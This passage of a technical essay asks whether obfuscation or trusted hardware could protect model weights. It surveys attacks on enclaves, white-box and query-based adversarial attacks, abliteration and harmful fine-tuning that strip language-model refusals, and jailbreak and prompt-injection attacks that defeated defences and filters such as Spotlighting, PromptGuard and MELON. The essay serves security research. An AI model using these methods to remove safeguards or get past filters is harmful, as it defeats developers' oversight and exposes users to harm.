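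*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) uses this weakness to attack language models protected by existing lightweight schemes. The attack broke all of the schemes and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The paper's replacement scheme also disguises the directions. It resists this attack but, like the earlier schemes, has no proof of security against every efficient attacker.

Shielding the whole model avoids these problems, but then the protection depends entirely on the hardware. A 2024 survey by Li and colleagues covers 43 published attacks on enclaves. Many need only software and infer secrets from side effects of the processor's work, such as timing. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, but researchers find new ones every year.

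Attacks by someone with physical access to the machine have also become cheap. Battering RAM, presented in 2025, uses about $50 of equipment to defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from the same year, costs under $1,000 and works on newer machines with DDR5 memory. It extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel hardware and undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine enclave, so a developer who trusts the key's signature will send it the weights.

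Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats these enclaves are meant to stop. This may be acceptable for a company that rents computing power from a large cloud provider, since outsiders would have to get into the data centre. It is a serious gap for a developer who hands a model to customers, because each customer owns the machine and can open it at leisure.

### Obfuscation with a trusted chip

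Trusted hardware can also make provable obfuscation much faster. The theorem that rules out a general virtual black box applies only to pure software, and Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in *HOP*, avoid it by using a secure processor. The customer receives an encrypted program that only this processor can run. The processor also disguises its memory accesses, because the order in which a program reads its memory can reveal what it is doing. Nayak and colleagues prove that the customer learns no more than a simulator could, provided that nobody can see inside the chip. Their prototype ran between 8 and 76 times slower than an unprotected system. That is slow for a large model, but it would take far less than 10²⁴ seconds.

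Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *HardCODE*, rely less on hardware. Their tamper-proof device only has to store one fixed-size secret key, and the rest of the construction uses techniques from ordinary block ciphers. They prove that it gives iO for all polynomial-size circuits, under heuristic but widely studied assumptions about those ciphers. They describe their implementation as the first practical demonstration of iO. It obfuscates C-17, a standard benchmark circuit with six gates and five input bits.

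A chip that only protects a key has a smaller attack surface than a full processor, and its makers can concentrate on securing it. But the proofs by Nayak and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues assume that the hardware's secrets stay hidden, so they guarantee no security once an attacker has extracted the key.

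## What does an attacker lose without the weights?

Suppose someone built an obfuscator fast enough for a real model, and the result was a true virtual black box. An attacker who downloaded the model could no longer compute gradients efficiently. They also could not interpret its internal states, retrain or edit it, reuse its layers in another network, or run the privacy attacks that read the weights. For language models, retraining and editing matter most, because they are the easiest ways to remove a model's safeguards.

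### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack on an image classifier starts from a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker runs the model on x and then works backwards through its layers to find the slope of the loss for every number in the image. This backward pass takes roughly twice as long as running the model. The attacker then moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

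x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. If one step does not fool the model, the attacker takes several smaller ones. After each step, they move any number that is more than ε from its original value back to within ε of it.

The changes are tiny, but there are a great many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If every slope is 0.001 in size, changing each number by one shade out of 255 raises the loss by about

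150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59.

A random pattern of equally small changes would typically move the loss by only about 0.0015, because most of the changes would cancel out.

An attacker who can only query the model and see its scores can measure the same slopes one at a time, by changing one input number and querying again. A full gradient then takes 150,529 queries, whereas an attacker with the weights can get it with about as much computation as three queries. More efficient query attacks need far fewer queries, but having the weights still saves a lot of computation.

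The virtual-black-box definition does not guarantee that this advantage disappears. It allows the simulator any polynomial number of queries, and estimating the gradient takes only one query per input number, plus one. An obfuscated model could therefore come with a second obfuscated program that outputs the whole gradient at once, and still meet the definition.

Known constructions would not supply such a program. The procedure by Kalavasis and colleagues produces a neural network whose weights anyone can read, so the recipient can compute its gradients. But the network first rounds its inputs to a grid, using very steep ramps, so its output is flat and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker would have to go back to comparing the answers to different queries.

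### The same model attacked both ways

Kalavasis and colleagues cite *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) to show how powerful white-box attacks can be. The main target was a network that detects computer-generated photographs. The paper measures its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Before the attacks, this detector's AUC was about 0.96.

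With the weights, Carlini and Farid reduced the fake-image detector's AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by at most one shade, so the detector rated nearly every fake as more genuine than the real photographs. They then attacked it without using the weights or querying it. They trained a weaker detector of their own, altered images to fool that one, and ran those images through the original, whose AUC fell to 0.22. Keeping the weights secret helped, but the detector still did worse than chance. Detectors of this kind were unusually fragile, so a more robust model might benefit more from secrecy.

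Gradients are less useful against language models because text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker has to use the gradient to suggest replacement tokens and then test them. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known attack takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials in total, to find a 20-token suffix. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching for text directly. When they attacked RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, a gradient-free method did slightly better than a gradient-based one. The gradient-free method used a second language model that learned by trial and error to write better jailbreaks.

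*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compares two simple attacks on the same models. The first, prefilling, needs only control over the input. It starts the model's answer with a fixed, agreeable opening and lets the model continue. The second, abliteration, requires access to the weights. It looks in the model's internal states for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights to suppress that direction, without any training. The paper also tests models with added safeguards, including SEAM, which aims to make harmful retraining ruin the model's general abilities.

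| Study | Target and measure | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Farid | Deepfake detector, AUC after the attack | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Model with the RPO defence, successful jailbreaks | 98% | 96% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers on the AdvBench test | 10% | 97% |
| Kuo and colleagues | The same model with SEAM | 7% | 96% |

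The last two rows exaggerate the value of the weights, because Kuo and colleagues tried one fixed opening but 96 different edits, and counted a prompt as a success if any edit worked. On the model with SEAM, the single edit that had done best on separate trial prompts worked on 84% of AdvBench, far more than the 7% for prefilling. On another test, HarmBench, one edit chosen this way worked on only 8% of prompts, but trying five raised that to 90%.

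Even so, the opening was a weak attack that nobody had tuned to the model. The RPO result suggests that a persistent search over inputs can close much of the gap. Without the weights, an attacker on a language model loses a quick and nearly certain method and has to use one that takes more work.

### Internal states, spare parts and training data

Abliteration depends on reading the model's internal states to find a refusal direction. The recipient of an obfuscated circuit can still record the value on every wire. If the circuit is a virtual black box, though, they could learn nothing from those values that they could not work out from queries, so they would have no such direction to find.

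Reusing parts of a model also requires the weights. For example, a developer can replace the last layer of a general image classifier and train the new layer to recognise plant diseases. The layer before the last might output 2,048 numbers for each image. If the classifier has ten labels, someone with only black-box access gets at most ten scores per image, which is much less information for training a new classifier.

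Some privacy attacks use the weights as well. An attacker can calculate how much a person's record would change the weights if training continued on it. Records from the training set tend to have less effect, because the model has already fitted them. A virtual black box would prevent this calculation, so the attacker would have to infer from the model's answers whether a record was in the training set.

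Kalavasis and colleagues add that white-box access makes defences such as differential privacy ineffective. This is true when a developer adds noise to the model's answers, since anyone with the weights can skip that step, but not when the model is trained with differential privacy, because that guarantee covers the weights themselves. Obfuscation would therefore be most useful for protecting noise added to answers, provided that the obfuscated program adds the noise itself.

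### Tampering with open weights

Fine-tuning uses gradients too, but changes the weights instead of the input. It repeats the step

θ ← θ − η·∇_θL(θ),

where θ stands for all the model's weights, η is a small number called the learning rate, and the loss L measures how far the model's answers are from those the trainer wants. To remove a model's safeguards, an attacker trains it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This often takes little training, because, as Kuo and colleagues point out, the model already has much of the relevant knowledge and only has to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

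Researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive this. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. Developers often report that such safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

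*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost those abilities is of little use.

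Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score was 0.88 without extra defences and 0.76 with TAR. But TAR also lowered the model's score on the general test, even before any attack, from about 0.45 to 0.18. A larger model did not do better, as a 70-billion-weight Llama model had a worst-case score of 0.93 in a smaller experiment.

None of the defences stopped the full-strength attacks, but they worked better against a deliberately weak attack, with no more than 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned by Hossain and colleagues, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore help against accidents, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

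Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They first tested ten earlier defences by measuring how quickly a model could gain biology knowledge that its developers had tried to remove or keep out. At the highest learning rate they used, every defence failed, and the average number of training steps this took ranged from 20 to 126 across the defences.

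They then built a stronger defence, SpecDef. It makes a weight matrix stretch its inputs much further in certain directions, then inserts a second matrix that cancels the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but its loss becomes so steep that ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model instead of retraining it. But an attacker who holds both matrices can multiply them together to recover the original matrix.

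Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the largest stretching factor in the model is M, an attacker can split each layer into k layers and reduce the factor to M^(1/k). For M = 10⁹ and k = 4, the factor falls to about 178. In one experiment, stretching factors in one layer had been multiplied by 10⁹. After the attacker added three layers, fine-tuning worked again and took 30 steps. The added size of the model grows only in proportion to k. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training cannot give security against a capable attacker, and suggest looking at cryptographic and hardware methods.

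SpecDef has the same weakness as the matrix scrambling proposed for phone apps, because the recipient still holds a working network and can train it.

The most durable defence so far is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights, then tested the models with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their strongest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the training documents. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as earlier methods withstood.

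Rosati and colleagues got a much less encouraging result for one of these models, which passed their threshold after about 126 steps. When the learning rate was cut to a third, it had not passed after 510 steps. The two teams used different learning rates and scored the models differently, so it is hard to say how durable filtering is. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

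*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) still lists durable safeguards as an open problem. It describes cryptographic protection as promising in principle but notes that nobody has demonstrated it on a model of frontier size.

### Why fine-tuning would fail on an ideally obfuscated model

The fine-tuning step needs the gradient with respect to θ, and an obfuscated circuit no longer contains θ. If the developer converts the circuit back into a network, the new network's weights describe logic gates. Changing them slightly would turn 0s and 1s into fractions and probably garble the output long before it made the model more compliant.

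An attacker might find something cleverer than ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection has to come from the definition of obfuscation. Suppose that one chatbot stores a dangerous fact in its weights but never reveals it, whatever the prompt, and that a second chatbot stores a false version of the fact but answers every prompt exactly as the first does. An attacker who received one of them in obfuscated form could not tell which it was, so no amount of retraining, editing or analysis could recover the fact.

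This protects only information that no prompt can extract. If even one jailbreak makes one of the chatbots reveal the fact and not the other, they don't compute the same function, and the argument fails. With ideal obfuscation, tampering with the model would therefore achieve no more than jailbreaking it. A developer who releases plain weights needs safeguards that survive retraining, which nobody can yet provide. If the model were obfuscated, its safeguards would only have to withstand jailbreaks, as they do when a model runs on a company's server.

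That requirement is still hard to meet, but a developer could put a filter for prompts and answers inside the obfuscated program, where the recipient could not switch it off.

### What legitimate users would lose

Obfuscation would preserve some of the benefits of open weights that Tse and colleagues list. A hospital could still run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and people with poor internet connections could use it offline. But many people download open weights to change them, and they could no longer retrain the model for a language its developer had neglected or for a specialised job. Researchers and outside auditors could no longer examine how the model works internally.

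A developer could make up for part of this by fine-tuning the model on request and sending each customer a newly obfuscated version. The developer would decide which changes to allow, and would have to catch customers who disguised harmful training data. Small research groups would again need the developer's permission, which open weights are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Changing the model from outside

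A recipient who cannot alter an obfuscated model can still build another program around it. The outer program can rewrite prompts, add documents to them, or throw away a refusal and ask again. If the model outputs a probability p(t) for each possible next token t, the outer program can also replace these with new probabilities

q(t) = p(t)·e^b(t) / Z,

where b(t) is a correction that raises or lowers the chance of token t, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The recipient can train a small network to supply the corrections. For each b(t), the slope of the usual training loss is q(t), minus 1 if t is the token that the trainer wants. Calculating it takes the model's probabilities but not its weights. A legitimate user could adjust the model's style this way, and an attacker could make refusals less likely. The developer can prevent this particular trick by putting the choice of token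 inside the obfuscated program.

An outer program can change how the whole system behaves, but with an ideally obfuscated copy of the model, it can do no more than it could by querying the original on a server. It can elicit what some prompt would elicit and add information of its own, but it can't extract knowledge that the model's outputs never reveal.

An attacker without the weights can sometimes supply knowledge a model lacks by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about material they had filtered out of the training data. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The added danger may be limited, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it.

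O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, and the models resisted drawing on the supplied passage. Only fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence they tried. Obfuscation would prevent the fine-tuning, so a safeguard that retraining can now remove might keep working. But better prompts could still defeat it, and circuit breaking is one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues overcame.

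## Which attacks need only inputs and outputs?

An attacker without the weights can still try inputs and learn from the outputs. Against an ordinary image classifier that returns scores, this can produce an adversarial example within a few dozen queries. If the classifier returns only labels, it usually takes thousands. Against language models, searching over text works at least as well as following gradients. These query attacks work unchanged on an obfuscated copy, because it returns the same outputs as the original.

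### Measuring a gradient from scores

The most direct approach is to estimate the gradient one input number at a time, as described earlier. A more accurate, two-sided version queries the model once with the number raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h. The slope for number i is roughly

(L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. With two queries for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image, one gradient takes 301,056 queries. An attack with 20 steps would take about six million.

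Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer because they changed all the numbers at once. Their attack draws n patterns of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, adds each one to the image and subtracts it, and combines the results:

g = (1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

P is the score of the label the attacker wants, and σ is the strength of the noise. Noise patterns that raise the score get a positive weight, and those that lower it get a negative one. The attacker then moves each number in the input a small step in the direction given by the sign of g, as in an ordinary gradient attack.

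The estimate g is very poor, but it takes few queries. In the earlier example, where every slope is 0.001 in size, using 50 random patterns (100 queries) gets each sign in g right only about 50.7% of the time. Over 150,528 numbers, a one-shade step based on g still raises the loss by about 0.0086, compared with 0.59 for the exact gradient. The attacker gets 1.5% of the effect with 0.03% of the queries the exact gradient needs, so each query achieves about 44 times as much.

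Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each of 1,000 images, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the model give that label. They could change each color value in an image by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255. They succeeded for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so measuring a single gradient one color value at a time would have taken 536,406 queries.

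They also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only its top few labels. The attack started with a picture that already had the desired label and moved it towards the original picture, checking that the label stayed on the list. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this took about 20,000 queries for one image.

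### Random search

An attacker can also do without gradients altogether. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. It picks a pattern at random from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and uses the model's scores to decide whether to keep the change.

Square Attack works on the same principle but chooses its changes better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set it up as follows:

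1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel up or down by the maximum amount ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour channel to either ε above or ε below the original image.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the right label's score and the best wrong label's score, and otherwise undo it.
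4. Repeat with new squares, which get smaller as the attack goes on, until the model gives a wrong label.

For a 224-by-224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. Squares work well against image classifiers because the early layers usually combine small square patches of pixels, so a solid block of colour can shift a layer's output more than scattered dots can. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead, each with its own random sign, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401.

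Those averages are for ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, with the same limit of 0.05. Square Attack fooled it on every correctly classified image in a sample of 1,000, with a median of 11 queries. The median was 24 for Inception v3 and 1 for a third network, VGG-16, so the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. These figures are much lower than those of Ilyas and colleagues, partly because Square Attack had the easier goal of causing any wrong label.

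Some models resist Square Attack much better. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested it on two classifiers of handwritten digits whose developers had used adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. They ran the attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run. It reduced one classifier's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack at the time. It reduced the other's to 92.58%, slightly lower than the 93.33% under the best white-box attack. Access to the weights gave attackers almost no advantage on either model, so hiding them would have added almost no robustness.

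### Models that return only a label

If the developer puts the rounding step inside the obfuscated program, the attacker sees only labels and usually cannot tell whether a small change to the input helped.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked classifiers that return only a label by using a substitute for the score. They start with an image that has the label they want, make many slightly noisy copies and count how many keep the label. If 45 out of 50 do, the image is probably further from losing the label than if only 30 do. The attack succeeded for 90% of images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. One commercial image classifier at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack with scores would have cost about $22 and one with labels alone about $6,500.

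Other attacks make better use of labels by looking for the decision boundary, the surface between inputs that get the right label and inputs that get a wrong one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image of pure noise that the model mislabels. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph, and then a small step towards the photograph. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still mislabels it, and otherwise goes back and tries another direction. The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. The noise gradually turns into an image that is very close to the photograph and still mislabeled.

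On ResNet-50, the attack's final changes to images were about as small as those of leading white-box attacks. Reaching that point took 1.2 million queries on average, although the changes became almost invisible much sooner. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. These models were harder to attack, and some of the altered images contained slightly noticeable noise.

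HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduces the number of queries by also learning from the steps that fail. Each round has three stages:

1. The attacker finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the mislabelled image and the photograph. For a 224-by-224 image this takes about 26 queries.
2. At the boundary, they add B small random patterns u_b, one at a time, and record φ_b = +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one. The average (1/B)·Σ φ_b·u_b points roughly along the gradient, because patterns that lean away from the right label are more likely to produce a wrong one.
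3. They take a step in that direction, halving its length until the result is still mislabelled.

The first round uses 100 random patterns, and later rounds use more. The table compares the two attacks on ResNet-50 when any wrong label counts as a success. It gives the typical change to each pixel value in the median image, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
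| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

A leading white-box attack also changes each number by about 0.6 shades, but it forces a particular wrong label. To do the same, HopSkipJump still needed changes of about 7 shades after 20,000 queries. Withholding scores and weights therefore gives some protection against an attacker who wants one specific mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, but much less against one who will accept any mistake. Label-only attacks have continued to improve. The method in *ADBA* (2024) significantly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet classifiers.

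### Attacks that use another model

An attacker may not need to query the model while searching for adversarial examples. They can compute the examples for a substitute trained on similar data and then try them on the real model, as Carlini and Farid did with the fake-image detector. Such examples often transfer from one network to another.

Brendel and colleagues cite work in which examples computed against several substitute models at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings. But Ilyas and colleagues note that transfer often fails, especially if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. An attacker without similar training data can make up inputs and have the target model label them, which is a step towards rebuilding the model. That worked for handwritten digits, but as of 2017 nobody had shown that it worked for more varied photographs.

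Obfuscation does not affect which transferred images succeed, but a developer can reduce transfer by changing how the model behaves. Brendel and colleagues report that training on adversarial examples from a range of substitute models was very successful in a 2017 competition. This training reduces transfer equally well whether or not the weights are public.

### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers have already tried to make models robust by making gradients hard to use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls "obfuscated gradients", which are missing, random or useless, so an attack that follows them fails. This is different from cryptographic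 obfuscation, because anyone could still read the models' code and weights.

One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ten bits, like the markings on a thermometer. A value of 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves all ten bits the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but treated each sudden step as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but good enough for the attack, which cut the model's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

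The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers' own tests had already suggested that the 80% figure was too high. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them.

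Other defences resized images at random or used random numbers inside the network. Athalye and colleagues overcame these by averaging the gradient over many random choices. Two defences ran the image through a long cleaning process before classifying it, which they approximated with a simpler process. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients completely and one partly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, which changes what the model has learned, and the attacks could not reduce their reported robustness.

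This history is not direct evidence against cryptographic obfuscation, because the attacker has to find a sudden step in the code to replace it with a ramp, and an ideal obfuscator would prevent that. Such an obfuscator would hide gradients as well as possible, but query attacks do not need to find the step. Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, the attack needed changes almost as small as those for an ordinary network. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar effect when they attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier with a kind of change it had not been trained on. A gradient attack with 100 restarts left its accuracy at 36%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

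Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing obfuscation itself in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*. They put an optical device inside an image classifier. The device scatters light through a material, which multiplies the input by a huge random matrix whose entries nobody knows. Someone with access to the device can estimate the matrix, but only slowly and imprecisely. Under white-box attacks on the rest of the network, the classifier's accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than an ordinary classifier's.

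The classifier also resisted query attacks somewhat better. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the strongest of three attacks fooled the ordinary network every time and the protected one 70% of the time on one set of images and 76% on another. Cappelli and colleagues point out that hidden parameters cannot explain this, because query attacks never use the parameters. They tested the parts of the defence separately and traced the improvement to the combination of their training method and the way the device rounds its input to single bits and mixes it. These change the function that the network computes, which an obfuscator must preserve, so obfuscation would not bring the same benefit.

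### Language models

Nasr and colleagues published a similar test of language-model defences in October 2025. They designed attacks for each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, for most of which the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. They considered attackers who could see the weights, the model's output scores, or only the generated text.

Their attacks all repeat a cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, and using the most promising ones to produce the next batch. The search and reinforcement-learning versions don't need the target's weights. In the search version, a second language model rewrites the best candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the second model's own weights are updated as it learns what works.

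Gradients are difficult to apply to whole tokens, and small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. An attack that proposes complete pieces of text and observes the model's actual response avoids both problems, so Nasr and colleagues generally prefer this kind of attack even when the weights are available.

| Defence | What it does | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
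| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% each |
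| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Looks for instructions hidden in documents | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads a document, and treats a failure as a sign of tampering. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the target model do a different task from the one its user had requested, with over 80% accuracy. The figures in the table come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best. They also do not show how well the defences would work against an attacker who can make only a few attempts, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

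MELON, a defense against malicious instructions planted in documents, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. It runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction in place of the user's request. If the model then tries to take the same actions, such as sending the same email, those actions probably come from the document and not from the user. Attackers who knew nothing about this design still succeeded 76% of the time, by chance finding text that worked only in the first run. Attackers who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time.

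People also did well without access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together defeated every defence in the scenarios used for comparison. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. These results suggest that a determined attacker could often find text that gets past a filter, even if obfuscation prevents them from removing it. However, Nasr and colleagues let the automated attack on the filters see the filter's confidence score, which a developer could keep inside the obfuscated program.

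### Privacy attacks that use only answers

Membership inference can work from a model's outputs because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Suppose a hospital's model gives a score above 0.999 to 20% of its training records but to only 2% of other patients' records. An attacker has someone's record and thinks there is an even chance it was in the training set. If a single query returns a score above 0.999, the chance rises to 20/22, or about 91%.

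Returning only labels makes membership inference harder but does not prevent it. The attacker can change the record slightly in many ways and see how much change it takes to alter the label. Training records often lie further from the decision boundary than other records, so they tend to keep their label under larger changes. HopSkipJump can measure that distance. Developers have also built defences specifically against membership inference, but Nasr and colleagues report that, as with defences against adversarial examples, later researchers often broke them with variants of known attacks.

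Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Suppose a face-recognition model has one label for each employee of a company. An attacker can start with a grey image and use a query attack to raise the score for one employee's name step by step. The result may resemble that person's face. It usually shows typical features of the label rather than a particular photograph, so model inversion reveals most when all the training images for a label show the same person. For a label like "dog", the attacker would learn little about any one picture. Language models can leak training data more directly, since the right prompt sometimes makes them repeat a memorised passage word for word.

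Obfuscation stops none of these attacks, so a developer would still need a defence such as differential privacy.

### Could adversarial examples be too hard to find?

The best argument that a black box might be enough to make a model robust comes from cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time could find an encryption key by trying every possibility, but nobody has that much time. Similarly, a model might have adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that such models exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

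The construction starts with any classifier that small input changes can fool, and changes the task so that each input also carries a digital signature. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Whoever creates an input generates a new key pair, signs the input, and attaches the signature and the public key. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it is valid, the classifier labels the input as before. Otherwise, it reports tampering.

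An attacker who alters the original input also needs a new valid signature, which is infeasible to forge. An error-correcting code spreads the public key over so many bits that replacing it with the attacker's own key would exceed the permitted amount of change. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible signature, and because signatures are short, the forged input would still be close to the original. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always return a label, such as one that reads road signs for a car. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against this version, while an unlimited attacker can fool it on half of the inputs.

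However, the classifier in these examples contains no secret. It only checks signatures, and the signing keys are kept elsewhere. The proof covers attackers with query access, but the attack would remain infeasible even if a developer published all the weights, so the protection does not come from hiding the classifier.

Obfuscation helps only if adversarial examples are easy to find with the weights and hard to find without them. A contrived example is an otherwise robust classifier that gives a wrong label whenever the lowest bits of 128 particular pixels match a secret string. Every image then has an adversarial example that changes no pixel by more than one shade. Anyone who reads the plain code can produce it immediately, but a guess succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸. The match is a password check, which cryptographers know how to obfuscate under suitable assumptions. So obfuscation can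 make a model more robust in principle.

There is little sign that adversarial examples for ordinary models are hidden like passwords, since Square Attack finds them for ResNet-50 in a median of 11 queries. The evidence is less clear for adversarially trained models. When attacks fail on 88% of digits, perhaps no adversarial examples exist for those digits, or perhaps current methods cannot find them. Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to prove stronger guarantees for such models if they considered only efficient attackers. But white-box attacks and query attacks failed on nearly the same number of digits, so if hidden examples exist, having the weights did not help attackers find them.

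Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness could make classifiers more robust on a natural task such as image classification, but they showed that any proof would need an assumption of the kind cryptographers make. Given a classifier and an image, a computer can write a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples, meaning nearby images that the classifier labels wrongly. If solutions usually exist but no efficient attacker can find them, then some problems in NP are hard on average. Proving such hardness without any assumption would also prove that P is not equal to NP.

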